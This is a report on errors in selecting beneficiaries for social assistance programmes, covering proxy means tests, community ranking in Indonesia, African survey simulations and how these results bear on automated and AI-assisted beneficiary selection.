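# What poverty targeting errors predict about automated beneficiary selection

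## How programmes choose beneficiaries and how selection errors are counted

Poverty targeting means choosing households so that a benefit, such as cash, subsidised food, health insurance or a school grant, goes to the poor. A government that knows what people earn can give the benefit to those who earn less than some threshold. Most governments in low- and middle-income countries do not know what most of their people earn, so they use a formula that estimates living standards from housing and possessions, a village meeting that ranks the residents, or a search of government records. Every method misses some poor households and selects some that are not poor, and economists have spent decades counting both kinds of error.

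Governments are now giving parts of beneficiary selection to AI systems. Few researchers have directly measured how well these systems identify the poor, so the record of older methods is the best available guide to how the new ones may fail. That record needs careful reading because two studies can use the same term for different quantities.

### Why programmes ration, and why incomes are hard to see

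Programmes usually choose beneficiaries because their budgets are limited. Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book. Ten people have incomes from $6 to $100, four of them fall below a poverty line of $20, and the government has $30 to spend. Giving everyone an equal share of $3 lifts none of the four over the line. Giving $15 each to the people with $8 and $11 lifts both over it, but the poorest person, who has $6, receives nothing. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes vs. Targeted Transfers*, show the same trade-off in survey data from Indonesia and Peru. With a fixed budget, a looser threshold admits more households but reduces what the others receive.

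Devereux, Masset and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers*, give two other reasons for targeting: a belief that help should go to people in need, and politicians' wish to win or keep particular groups of supporters. They also note that the budget argument does not always hold. For example, if 80 per cent of a population is poor and finding the other 20 per cent would cost more than a fifth of the budget, paying everyone is more efficient.

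A government can observe wages easily when most people work for large firms, but not when they work informally, by farming small plots, taking casual jobs or running unregistered businesses. Hanna and Olken cite estimates that 87.5 per cent of employed people in Indonesia and 79 per cent in Peru earn less than the income tax threshold. The tax system therefore holds little or no information about them. Asking people what they earn does not solve the problem, because a household that wants the benefit has a reason to understate its income and nobody can verify the answer.

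### Four ways to select

A means test compares a household's income, assets or both with a threshold, often after officials have checked the figures against independent sources. Grosh and colleagues consider it the natural first choice wherever a country can carry it out, because it has no built-in statistical error. A hybrid means test verifies documented income, such as a salary, and estimates the rest, such as earnings from a small farm. In countries where informal work dominates, either test may still exclude the richest households but not identify the poorest.

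A proxy means test (PMT) selects households by their predicted consumption instead of their income. Statisticians start with a research survey that records consumption and visible traits, such as roof, walls, family size and motorbike ownership, from households with no benefit at stake. A regression finds the weights that best predict consumption from those traits. Enumerators then record the same traits for candidates door to door, a computer applies the weights, and the programme pays households whose predicted consumption falls below a cutoff. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, describe a version that the Indonesian government built from 49 indicators, with separate weights for each district. Programmes use visible traits on the assumption that a house is harder to hide than income. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use PMTs, according to *On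 the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

Community-based targeting, in which residents or local leaders rank or name the poor, is based instead on the assumption that wealth is harder to hide from neighbours than from the state. In Alatas and colleagues' Indonesian experiment, a facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end for the best-off households and the other for the poorest. He drew name cards in random order and asked the meeting to place each household relative to those already on the string. The neighbourhoods had 54 households on average, and the ranking took about an hour and forty minutes. The government had fixed the number of places in advance and paid that many households, starting with those ranked poorest. Neighbours may know about an illness or a lost job that a list of assets doesn't show. They may also favour their relatives or define poverty differently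 from the ministry.

In record matching, officials or software look up each applicant in other state registers, which may cover births and deaths, social security contributions, land, vehicles and other benefits. A match can support a claim or lead to its rejection, as when the vehicle register lists a car under the applicant's name. Where much work is informal, an empty search result is poor evidence of need, because casual labourers leave few records and so do some people who are quite well off. Grosh and colleagues warn that when several programmes share a registry, one failure of outreach or processing can exclude a household from all of them.

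Programmes often combine these methods. In about a third of the villages that Alatas and colleagues studied, villagers at a community meeting listed one and a half times as many households as there were places, and a PMT was then used to choose the final beneficiaries from that list. In this report, a layer is one selector or checker, such as the meeting or the PMT, and the selection pipeline is the whole sequence from finding households to the final list.

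### Two errors and two denominators

Suppose a district has 1,000 households, of which 200 are poor. A programme has 200 places and gives 100 of them to poor households.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Not poor | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Exclusion error is the share of poor households that the programme does not select. Inclusion error is the share of selected households that are not poor.

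Exclusion error = poor households not selected ÷ all poor households = 100 ÷ 200 = 50%

Inclusion error = non-poor households selected ÷ all selected households = 100 ÷ 200 = 50%

In machine-learning terms, exclusion error is one minus recall and inclusion error is one minus precision. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) uses both formulas to evaluate PMTs that take account of neighbouring regions.

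Other studies divide the 100 non-poor recipients by the 800 non-poor households, which lowers the figure from 50 to 12.5 per cent, but they usually still call it "inclusion error". Both figures are legitimate. A finance ministry can use the first to see what share of its spending misses the poor, if every recipient gets the same amount. The second is a non-poor household's chance of receiving the benefit, and it looks reassuringly small whenever the programme is small and the non-poor are many. Alatas and colleagues use the second measure and report that 20 per cent of non-poor households received the transfer across their three methods combined. Based on their sample counts, those households made up roughly 44 per cent of recipients.

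Programme size ties exclusion and inclusion together. Coverage is the share of all households that the programme selects. Multiply it by one minus the inclusion error, and the product is the share of all households that are both poor and selected. Divide that by the poverty rate to get the fraction of the poor whom the programme reaches. Exclusion error is the remainder:

Exclusion error = 1 − coverage × (1 − inclusion error) ÷ poverty rate

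For the district above, this is 1 − 0.20 × 0.50 ÷ 0.20, or 50 per cent. When there are exactly as many places as poor households, coverage and the poverty rate cancel and the two errors are equal. As the table shows, each place that goes to a non-poor household then leaves one poor household without a place.

With only 100 places for the 200 poor households, even perfect selection would exclude half of them. With 400 places, at least half the recipients would have to be non-poor. We can therefore learn little about a selection method from its error rate without knowing the programme's size. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid, gives an example from survey data for Kismayo in Somalia. Selecting the top 15 per cent of the ranking left out 62 per cent of the households in the more severe food-insecurity phases, and about 19 per cent of the selected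 households did not belong to that group. Lengthening the list to match the size of the group, without reordering the households, brought both errors to about 35 per cent.

The identity also helps show which denominator a study used. In Hanna and Olken's simulation for Peru, 28 per cent of the population is poor, and the programme that raises welfare most covers about 18 per cent of the population. Its exclusion error is 52.4 per cent and its inclusion error is 6.4 per cent. These figures imply that 26 per cent of recipients are non-poor, so the 6.4 per cent must be a share of all non-poor people.

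Even specialists sometimes confuse the share of non-poor households that are selected with the share of selected households that are non-poor. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) write in *Reaching Poor People*, an article on PMTs in Africa for the IMF's magazine, that the tests on average count 80 per cent of poor households as non-poor and 40 per cent of non-poor households as poor. If that were literally true, with a fifth of households below the poverty line, 89 per cent of the selected households would be non-poor, compared with 80 per cent under a lottery. But the authors also find that PMTs can at least halve inclusion error in most of the countries they studied, which is possible only if the 40 per cent is a share of the selected households.

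Summary scores have the same ambiguity. The targeting differential, for example, is the percentage of the poor whom the programme reaches minus the inclusion error. The formula that Grosh and colleagues print measures inclusion error as a share of recipients, so the programme in the table scores 50 − 50 = 0. If inclusion error is measured as a share of the non-poor instead, the programme scores 37.5.

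### The reference measure

Calculating either error requires an independent measure of need, called the reference measure, which in most of this research is consumption per person in a household survey. The errors depend as much on the choice of threshold as on the choice of measure. In the earlier example of ten people with $30 to share among them, the programme might pick the people with $11 and $15. Both are below the $20 poverty line, so the inclusion error against that line is zero. But if the government meant to reach the poorest fifth, neither should have been picked and both intended recipients were missed, so the inclusion and exclusion errors are each 100 per cent. Grosh and colleagues recommend judging a method against the threshold that the programme used.

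Some decisions that were right at the time also appear as errors in surveys. Grosh and colleagues imagine a poor household that joins a three-year programme, buys poultry with the money and is above the threshold when surveyed two years later. It appears as an inclusion error. A household that lost its income a few days before the interview and has not yet applied appears as an exclusion error. Alatas and colleagues say that mistakes in measuring consumption probably inflate their error rates, though by the same amount for every method they compared.

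A yes-or-no count also leaves out the depth of poverty, so missing the person with $6 counts the same as missing the person with $15. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) therefore grades selection rules by the squared distance between each household's income after the transfer and the poverty line, which gives large shortfalls far more weight than small ones. Most field studies use the simpler count, which is easier to compare across countries.

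### Specification errors and execution errors

Alatas and colleagues illustrate what a PMT can miss with a family that lives in a large house but is now poor because its earner has fallen ill and cannot work. The formula responds to lasting assets, so the house pushes the family's predicted consumption above the cutoff. The programme turns the family away even if the enumerator records every trait correctly and the computer applies every weight correctly. The eligibility specification is the written definition, formula or instruction that sets out who should receive the benefit. Rejecting this family is a specification error, a wrong selection that occurs even when staff and machines apply the specification perfectly.

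Under a different rule, any household without a working adult qualifies, so the family is eligible. But a clerk or a piece of software mistakes an old payslip for a current one and records the earner as employed, and the programme refuses the family again. This is an execution error, which occurs when a person or software misapplies the specification or applies it to wrong data.

A survey of recipients would count the two refusals identically, but they need different fixes. Reading documents more accurately would get the family accepted under the second rule but not under the first. Mistakes can also offset each other. An enumerator who records the large house as a small one breaks the PMT's rules but may get money to a family that needs it.

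Devereux and colleagues make a similar distinction between targeting errors "by eligibility" and "by poverty". Their example is a pension for people over 60. A rich 70-year-old who draws it is a correct recipient by eligibility but an error by poverty. *Targeting Social Transfer Programmes*, a paper on a randomised trial of three selection methods in northern Kenya, also compares design errors with implementation errors. It concludes that accuracy depended strongly on how staff carried out each method and on their capacity to do so.

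An AI system that follows a rule more faithfully than a tired official can remove execution errors, but it will reproduce every specification error in the rule. The two kinds of error are easy to tell apart when the rule is a formula. They are harder to separate when the rule is a written instruction to a language model, because a vague instruction leaves the model to supply part of the definition of poverty.

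### The steps of an automated pipeline

Grosh and colleagues describe a delivery chain that runs from outreach and registration through assessment and enrolment to notification and payment. The selection part of this chain has seven steps when software does much of the work.

1. Finding households. A census, an existing register or an outreach campaign supplies the candidates. No later step can select a household that is missing here.
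2. Reading documents. Staff or software turn forms, payslips and identity papers into data.
3. Linking records. The system looks for each applicant in other registers, and a shared name or a mistyped number can attach a stranger's car to a poor family.
4. Scoring. A formula or model estimates how poor the household is.
5. Applying rules. The system compares the score with the cutoff and adds conditions such as residence or age.
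6. Checking. An official, a community meeting or a second system reviews some or all of the provisional decisions.
7. Notifying. The programme tells households the outcome and how to appeal. An eligible family that never receives the letter may go without just as if the programme had refused it.

Specification errors come mainly from scoring and the rules. Execution errors can start at any step, and a mistake in reading a document carries unnoticed into every later step unless a checker goes back to the original.

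An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task, for example by opening documents and querying records. In principle, one agent could do most of this list alone, but the uses that American states have announced are narrower. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, from June 2026, describes chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and a Florida budget item for an AI system that checks eligibility for food benefits. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims, and AI is taking over some of the periodic reviews of existing recipients. These tasks involve reading, applying rules, checking and notifying. Linking records is a known weak point, and Axios reports that slightly different income figures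 on two applications can keep an eligible person from receiving a benefit. None of the announced uses requires AI to estimate the living standard of a household whose income is unrecorded, which is the purpose of PMTs.

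## What household surveys show about the errors built into a poverty formula

Researchers can measure the specification errors of a PMT without running a programme. They fit the formula to a household survey that recorded both consumption and visible traits, then compare each household's predicted consumption with its recorded consumption. A careful test fits the formula on some households and applies it to others, because any formula looks more accurate on the households used to set its weights. The simulation excludes errors staff make when running a programme, such as recording a trait wrongly, losing a form or favouring a relative, so the remaining errors come from the formula or from mistakes in the survey.

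### Why a regression overrates the poorest

The usual PMT is a linear regression. For each household,

y = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + e

where y is the logarithm of consumption per person, the x's are traits such as floor type and family size, and e is the residual, the part of y that the traits do not explain. The household's score is the prediction, ŷ = y − e. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible, and such weights leave the residual uncorrelated with the prediction. The covariance between the residual and actual consumption is therefore

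Cov(y, e) = Cov(ŷ + e, e) = Var(e)

which is positive unless the traits predict consumption perfectly. Households with low consumption tend to have negative residuals, which means that their predictions are too high. The predictions for the richest households tend to be too low.

A family may be very poor partly because it has six children and little schooling, and partly because its harvest failed and it owes money to a trader. The regression can use only the children and the schooling, so its estimate of the family's consumption is too close to the average. *A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2016) simulated PMTs on surveys from nine African countries. For the poorest fifth of households, predicted consumption was roughly 50 to 100 per cent above actual consumption, depending on the country.

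The formula overrates how well off poor households are, and it also ranks households in the wrong order, because failed harvests and debts differ between households with the same traits. If its only error were to overrate every poor household by the same amount, a programme could pay those with the lowest scores.

### A worked example

Suppose that log consumption and its prediction follow a joint normal distribution, and that R², the share of the variation in log consumption that the traits explain, is 0.5. The correlation between the two is then √0.5, or 0.71. The poorest 20 per cent of households are those more than 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, and the programme selects the 20 per cent with the lowest predictions. Let Φ₂(h, h; r) be the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation r both fall below h. The share of all households that are both poor and selected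 is

Φ₂(−0.84, −0.84; 0.71) = 0.114

Dividing the overlap by 0.20 shows that the programme reaches 57 per cent of the poor and misses 43 per cent. The beneficiary list is the same size as the target group, so the inclusion error is also 43 per cent. For the poorest 10 per cent, the cutoffs are at −1.28, the overlap is 0.047 and the programme misses 53 per cent. A lottery would miss 80 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second.

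The errors change if the programme selects every household whose predicted consumption is below the poverty line. Predicted consumption varies less than actual consumption, so the formula places only 12 per cent of households below the line, when 20 per cent actually are. Exclusion error rises to 61 per cent and inclusion error falls to 33 per cent, although the formula ranks the households as before. Published error rates can differ widely just because the selection rules differ.

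### Measured errors in thirteen countries

Brown and colleagues used surveys of 2,650 to 10,265 households in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. Their basic formula contained traits that programmes commonly use, including building materials, toilet type, cooking fuel, household composition and the education and occupation of the household head. Its R² averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.32 in Ethiopia to 0.64 in Burkina Faso. They set each country's poverty line so that 20 per cent of people were below it.

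| Formula | Share selected at the poverty line | Inclusion error | Exclusion error | Both errors if 20% are selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic traits, ordinary regression | 8% | 48% | 81% | 51% |
| About twice as many traits, ordinary regression | 11% | 36% | 64% | 46% |
| Basic traits, quantile regression | about 42% | 62% | 19% | 51% |
| Basic traits, regression on the poor only | about 91% | 78% | 0.4% | 66% |

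These are population-weighted averages over the nine countries. The shares selected in the last two rows are calculated from the average errors, using the coverage identity in the previous section. According to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, the journal version, *A poor means test?* (2018), has lower average errors for the basic formula, at about 37 per cent for inclusion and 72 per cent for exclusion.

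As in the worked example, the basic formula puts too few households below the poverty line. In Mali, the extreme case, only one household in the survey had predicted consumption below the line, and it was not poor, so both errors were 100 per cent. When Brown and colleagues instead selected the 20 per cent with the lowest predictions, the error in Mali was 55 per cent. Across the nine countries, it ranged from 39 per cent in Nigeria to 62 per cent in Ethiopia. When they raised the line so that 40 per cent of people were poor, and selected 40 per cent, the average error was 32 per cent.

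Brown and colleagues' quantile regression reduces exclusion error from 81 to 19 per cent by selecting about five times as many households. An ordinary regression estimates the average consumption of households with given traits, while the quantile regression estimates the level that only the poorest fifth of such households fall below. Its predictions are therefore lower, so more households qualify. When both methods select 20 per cent of the population, exclusion error is 51 per cent for each. The quantile method corrects a badly placed cutoff, which is useful if the programme can afford the longer list, but it hardly improves the ranking of households.

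In *Targeting the Poorest*, a report for the Australian aid agency, Kidd and Wylde (2011) avoided the cutoff problem by setting the share of people counted as poor equal to the share the programme covers, which makes the two errors equal. They used existing formulas for Bangladesh, Indonesia and Sri Lanka and built one for Rwanda. The errors were between 44 and 55 per cent at 20 per cent coverage, and between 57 and 71 per cent at 10 per cent.

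These errors are somewhat higher than the normal model predicts. Bangladesh's formula had an R² of 0.56, which implies an error of about 40 per cent at 20 per cent coverage, but the error measured in the survey was 46 per cent. For Indonesia, with an R² of 0.37, the corresponding figures are 50 and 55 per cent. The gap is probably because R² describes the fit over the whole population, while Kidd and Wylde found that the scores barely distinguish between households at the poor end. Yes-or-no questions can separate a family with a refrigerator from one without, but many of the poorest families give the same answers. Some questions also miss useful detail. If a form asks only whether a household keeps animals, the owner of one cow gets the same score as the owner of a hundred.

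Most of the wrongly selected households in Bangladesh were between the 20th and 40th percentiles of consumption. Brown and colleagues also found that many wrongly selected households were close to the poverty line. A PMT is therefore much better at excluding the rich than at distinguishing the poorest from the moderately poor.

### Choices that change who is selected

The analyst who builds a formula also makes choices that have no single correct answer, such as how to compare large families with small ones. Dividing consumption by the number of people treats a baby's needs as equal to an adult's, while counting each child as half an adult makes families with many children look better off. Two formulas that differ only in this choice can have nearly the same error rate but exclude different families. When Kidd and Wylde ran their formulas both ways, the total error hardly changed, but the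 outcome changed for 8 to 12 per cent of target households in Rwanda and Indonesia and for more than 16 per cent in Bangladesh.

Analysts must also decide how to handle missing answers. In the Sri Lankan survey, only 344 of 5,619 households had a recorded answer for every trait in the formula. An analyst can discard the other households or assume that a blank means the family does not own the item, and the two choices produce different weights. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) notes that studies of proxy means tests rarely discuss missing data properly.

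A formula also becomes less accurate as its survey data gets older. Brown and colleagues fitted the basic formula to the first round of surveys in five countries, then applied the same weights to the traits the same households reported one or two years later. With 20 per cent of people selected, the error was higher than in the original test in all five countries, rising from 39 to 48 per cent in Nigeria and from 62 to 68 per cent in Ethiopia. In practice, the gap between survey and use is often longer. For the Progress out of Poverty Index, a short scorecard available in 59 countries, an average of 3.9 years passed between the survey and the scorecard's release. Errors caused by old weights are still specification errors, because the programme applies its formula correctly.

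### Mistakes in the survey itself

Some apparent targeting errors are survey errors. If a family forgets to report the food it grew, the survey may count it as poor when it is not. A formula that correctly classifies the family as not poor will then appear to have made an exclusion error.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a fifth of the variation in recorded log consumption is random noise unrelated to the traits. The traits would then explain 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent, of the variation in true consumption. The formula would miss 36 per cent of the households truly in the poorest fifth, compared with 43 per cent if recorded consumption is treated as exact, so the noise would account for about a sixth of the measured error.

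To check for noise, Brown and colleagues averaged each household's consumption over survey rounds, which partly cancels random mistakes. Among those selected at the poverty line, the share who were not poor fell in four of the five countries. But when the list was fixed at 20 per cent, the error fell only in Malawi and Tanzania, and rose by two or three percentage points in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda. The check is incomplete because averaging cannot remove a mistake that a household repeats in every round, but it gives little reason to think that noise explains most of the errors.

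Errors in consumption data that follow a pattern can make a poverty formula less accurate. Gazeaud (2020), in *Proxy Means Testing Vulnerability to Measurement Errors?*, used a Tanzanian experiment that randomly assigned eight designs of consumption questionnaire to more than 4,000 households. Compared with formulas built on the most reliable consumption data, formulas built on the less reliable designs had 5 to 27 per cent lower predictive performance, and they made 10 to 34 per cent more targeting errors when an absolute poverty line defined who was poor. These are relative changes, so a 34 per cent rise would increase an error rate of 30 per cent to about 40 per cent.

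The effect was small and mostly not statistically significant when the programme selected a fixed share of households. *A very poor means test?* (2020), Gazeaud's summary of the work, cites earlier evidence that survey errors pull households towards the average, understating high consumption relative to low consumption. If recorded log consumption were an exact but compressed copy of the true figure, every weight in the regression would shrink in the same proportion. Fewer predictions would then fall below a fixed line, but the order of the households would not change. A programme can therefore avoid much of this problem by paying a set number of the lowest-scoring households.

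### From errors to poverty

A method with a high error rate might still reduce poverty well. Brown and colleagues tested this by giving each simulated programme a budget equal to the country's total poverty gap, the sum that would lift every poor person exactly to the line if the government knew everyone's consumption. The poverty rate was 20 per cent before any payments. An equal payment to everyone in the country reduced it to 17.1 per cent. A payment for each child under 14, up to three per household, also requires no prediction and reduced it to 17.0 per cent. The basic formula, with an equal payment to each person it selected, reduced it to 16.3 per cent, the quantile method to 15.5 per cent, and the formula with extra traits to 15.4 per cent.

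More than three-quarters of the poor remained poor under every one of these schemes, although a government with perfect information could have ended poverty with the same money. In Ethiopia, Malawi and Mali, the basic formula did worse than paying everyone. Poverty in Mali did not fall at all, because the whole budget went to one household that was not poor.

Varying payments by predicted need did little to reduce poverty. Brown and colleagues tried paying each household the gap between the poverty line and its predicted consumption, scaled to the same budget, and measured poverty with the Watts index, which gives more weight to the poorest. These payments lowered the index only from 0.067 to 0.066, while equal payments to everyone the basic formula selected lowered it to 0.048. The formula overestimates the consumption of the poorest so much that its estimates of how poor they are have little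 value.

Using old survey data weakens the case for the formula further. With weights from the earlier survey round, the basic formula left 18.6 per cent of people poor, compared with 17.0 per cent under equal payments to everyone. That result comes from Ethiopia and Nigeria, where the old formula put almost none of the poor below the line and poverty hardly fell. In Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda, the formula still did slightly better than equal payments. Much of the damage came from an outdated cutoff, which a programme could avoid by selecting a fixed share of households.

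These results support part of the objection to counting errors. The basic formula roughly halved the inclusion error compared with paying everyone, but reduced poverty by less than one percentage point more. Across the nine countries, however, the formula tended to leave more poverty where it excluded more of the poor. Inclusion error was a weaker predictor of the remaining poverty, though nine countries are too few to settle the matter.

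### What machine learning adds

A linear regression gives each trait the same weight everywhere, unless the analyst specifies otherwise. A more flexible model can give a motorbike more weight in a region where it indicates wealth than in one where it is commonplace. *How to Harness the Power of Data and Inference*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2022 book on targeting, concludes that such models bring modest gains on standard survey data and that new variables are likely to bring larger ones. When both were used, errors fell from around 30 to 24 per cent in Costa Rica and from around 38 to 28 per cent in Colombia.

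Recent work reports further gains, but some of them depend on how many households are selected. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray grouped neighbouring Indonesian districts into clusters and fitted a separate model in each, using about 1.5 million survey records and a poverty line at the 40th percentile. They report that exclusion error fell from 28 per cent with a linear regression without clusters to 20 per cent with a Naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability that a household is poor by treating its traits as independent clues. Inclusion error, however, rose from 28 to 43 per cent. By the coverage identity, the regression selected about 40 per cent of households and the classifier about 56 per cent.

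Adding clusters lowered the classifier's exclusion error from 29 per cent, with almost no change in its inclusion error. The regression's exclusion error stayed at 28 per cent when clusters were added, while its inclusion error rose to 32 per cent. The published rates do not show whether the classifier would outperform the plain regression if both selected the same number of households.

*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* keeps the budget the same but changes how the programme uses its predictions. The usual approach treats each prediction as exact and gives the most money to the households with the largest predicted gaps, many of which look so poor partly by chance. The paper's alternative estimates the spread of expected consumption across the population, pulls imprecise predictions towards more typical values, and divides the budget according to the adjusted gaps. This reduces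 the largest payments and spreads the money over more households.

The paper tests the rule on the same nine African surveys. In each of 500 repetitions per country, it fits the formula on 500 households and divides a small budget among the rest, with 40 per cent of people counted as poor. With the same predictions, the new rule reached 12.3 per cent of the poor and the usual approach reached 7.0 per cent. The usual approach reached 11.0 per cent with predictions from XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The new rule also reduced the poverty gap by as much as the usual approach while spending 6.7 per cent less. Using it adds almost no cost because the programme collects no new data.

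By the paper's squared-distance score, the new rule still achieved only 24.5 per cent of the improvement that a government with perfect information could make with the same budget. XGBoost achieved 20.7 per cent and the usual approach 14.6 per cent. In Ethiopia, where the traits explained only 12 per cent of the variation in consumption among households outside the fitting sample, all three rules scored worse than making no payments. The score penalises payments that push people above the poverty line, and much of the money went to people who were not poor or needed less than they received.

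A government may also gain more from adding places than from improving its poverty formula. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* examines the same joint normal model as the worked example and counts how many of the worst-off a programme reaches. When the programme has few places, a small increase in capacity raises that number far more than a similar increase in R².

A model's apparent accuracy also depends on the data and the measure it is compared with. The paper on *AllotNet*, the humanitarian-aid model, which was trained only on synthetic data, compares the model's ranking with a food-consumption score in four household surveys. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical, was between 0.70 and 0.80 in three surveys. It was 0.29 in the fourth, where all the income figures were estimated rather than recorded. Some of the agreement is built in because the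 food-consumption score is also one of the model's inputs.

### A floor set by the data

Any model that ranks households by their recorded traits has to give the same score to households with the same record. Suppose that ten families give identical answers to every question and three of them are poor. A programme that selects all ten pays seven families that are not poor, and one that selects none misses three that are. It can draw lots among the ten, but no algorithm can identify the three from those answers. In regression terms, the highest R² that any model can reach with traits x is

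1 − E[Var(y | x)] ÷ Var(y)

where Var(y | x) is the variation in log consumption among households with the same traits. A better model moves closer to this limit, and only better data can raise it.

In the worked example, errors fall slowly as R² rises. At 20 per cent coverage, raising R² from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces the error from 43 to 29 per cent. An R² of 0.9, far above anything in these surveys, still leaves an error of 18 per cent. When Brown and colleagues nearly doubled the number of traits, average R² rose from 0.53 to 0.61 and the error fell by five percentage points. In countries with data on food security and recent shocks, adding those data made almost no further difference.

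These simulations tested regressions and machine-learning models, so any conclusion about language models is an inference. An AI system that scores households from an existing questionnaire should make somewhat fewer specification errors than a linear formula, but it should still miss a large share of the poorest when the program has few places. The modest gains from flexible models suggest that linear formulas already use much of the information in the usual household traits. An AI agent that asks about a failed harvest or reads a hospital bill could do better, because it would have information the questionnaire didn't collect.

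## Field comparisons of formulas, community rankings and phone data

Researchers have run different targeting methods in real communities and compared the lists of recipients with separately collected consumption data. They did this because a survey simulation cannot show how a village meeting would rank the same households, or how a formula performs once enumerators go door to door.

### The Indonesian experiment

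Alatas and colleagues ran an experiment with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods (sub-villages) from November 2008 to March 2009. The government's national cash programme had provoked protests over who was on its lists, and more than 2,000 village officials had refused to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 209 neighbourhoods to a PMT, 214 to community ranking, and the rest to a combination of the two. Each selected household received a single payment of about $3. Beforehand, a survey firm recorded the consumption of about nine households in each neighbourhood without mentioning the experiment.

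The PMT's district formulas, built from the same 49 indicators, had an average R² of 0.48. The appendix by Alatas and colleagues shows a range from 0.28 to 0.61, which means that largely the same questions explained about twice as much of the variation in consumption in some districts as in others.

In the community neighbourhoods, 45 per cent of households attended the ranking meeting. Villagers spent 15 minutes listing what distinguishes poor households from better-off ones, then placed the name cards along the string. Neither they nor the facilitator knew during the meeting how many places there were, so nobody could tell exactly where the cutoff would fall.

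Across all the neighbourhoods, the programme excluded 53 per cent of poor households, and roughly 44 per cent of its recipients were non-poor. A lottery for the same number of places would have excluded about 70 per cent of poor households, and about 65 per cent of its recipients would have been non-poor.

The proxy means test (PMT) misclassified 30 per cent of all households, and the meetings misclassified about three percentage points more, a gap statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Most of the gap came from payments to non-poor households. Under the PMT, 18 per cent of non-poor households received payments, compared with almost 23 per cent under the meetings. As a result, roughly 41 per cent of recipients were non-poor under the PMT and 48 per cent under the meetings. The PMT excluded 52 per cent of the poor, and the exclusion rate under the meetings was not detectably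 different.

Even the PMT did worse than the joint normal model in the previous section predicts. With an R² of 0.48 and the same number of places, the model implies an exclusion error of about 43 per cent. The neighbourhood quotas probably explain part of the difference, because a family in a very poor neighbourhood could miss out even if its score was lower than that of a recipient elsewhere. Alatas and colleagues calculate that the PMT would have beaten the meetings by six points if the programme had compared scores across neighbourhoods. Recording errors and noise in the consumption data may explain some of the rest.

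The meetings did at least as well as the PMT at including the poorest. Among the poorer half of poor households, the PMT excluded 48 per cent and the meetings about one percentage point fewer, a difference well within chance. The meetings made their extra mistakes mainly near the cutoff, so recipients' average consumption was almost the same under both methods. In a simulation with monthly payments of about $10, the PMT reduced the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 per cent and the meetings reduced it to 32.0 per cent, a difference that was also within chance.

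### Why the meetings chose different households

Alatas and colleagues found little evidence for one possible explanation, that local leaders steered the money to their relatives. To test it, they randomly restricted half of the meetings to no more than seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. Attendance fell from 48 to 18 per cent of households, but the error rate hardly changed. Leaders and their relatives were also about seven percentage points less likely to be selected in neighbourhoods that used community ranking than in those that used PMT.

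Tiredness explains some of the errors. Ranking 75 households takes at least 363 comparisons, and because the cards were in random order, the researchers could compare households ranked early with those ranked late. In the community neighbourhoods, the first household was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, although this estimate is not quite significant at the 10 per cent level. Early in the meetings, villagers were slightly more accurate than the PMT, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the main reason for their errors.

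The researchers found stronger evidence that villagers had a different idea of poverty. Before the experiment, they had asked the surveyed households to rank one another privately and to rate their own standing on a six-step ladder. They used rank correlations to measure how closely each method's ranking matched these opinions.

| Compared with | PMT neighbourhoods | Community neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
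| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| The neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The meetings' rankings matched consumption less closely than the formula's did, but they better matched how residents ranked each other and rated themselves. Some of the agreement with neighbours' private rankings is unsurprising, because the same people may repeat the same mistakes in public. The self-ratings are a more independent check, and they also matched the meetings' rankings more closely.

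Villagers' rankings differed from consumption in consistent ways. Among households with the same consumption per person, villagers ranked widows as poorer and large families as better off, presumably because members of large families share costs. They also ranked families related to local leaders as better off, and these families may be able to get help in a crisis. Neighbours also had information that the PMT did not capture. Among households with the same PMT score, neighbours still tended to rank those with higher consumption as better off.

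Suppose the last place could go to a widow or to a married couple who consume slightly less per person. If the meeting picks the widow, that counts as one inclusion error and one exclusion error when measured by consumption. Villagers who think the widow has less to fall back on would call both decisions correct. Part of the measured error in community targeting is therefore disagreement about the target. The size of that part is uncertain because Alatas and colleagues cannot completely rule out that villagers lacked some of the information in the PMT.

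A government could base its formula on the villagers' view of need. *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance* (2022) proposes a formula that uses verifiable traits, as a PMT does, but takes its weights from community rankings instead of consumption data. The same question of how to define need arises, by inference, when an agency instructs a language model to select "the neediest households". An auditor who checks the result against consumption alone cannot tell whether the model misjudged a household's consumption or applied a broader idea of need.

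Residents preferred the community meetings to the PMT. The programme's suggestion boxes received an average of 1.7 complaints per PMT neighbourhood, and about 60 per cent fewer per community neighbourhood. Fifty-seven per cent of neighbourhood heads considered the PMT an appropriate method, compared with about 94 per cent for the community ranking. Satisfaction was just as high where only a few leaders had attended, so taking part in person does not seem to explain the preference. The meetings were also cheaper, at $65 per village compared with $146 for the PMT, or $110 compared with $153 if residents' time is included.

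### Larger payments and other countries

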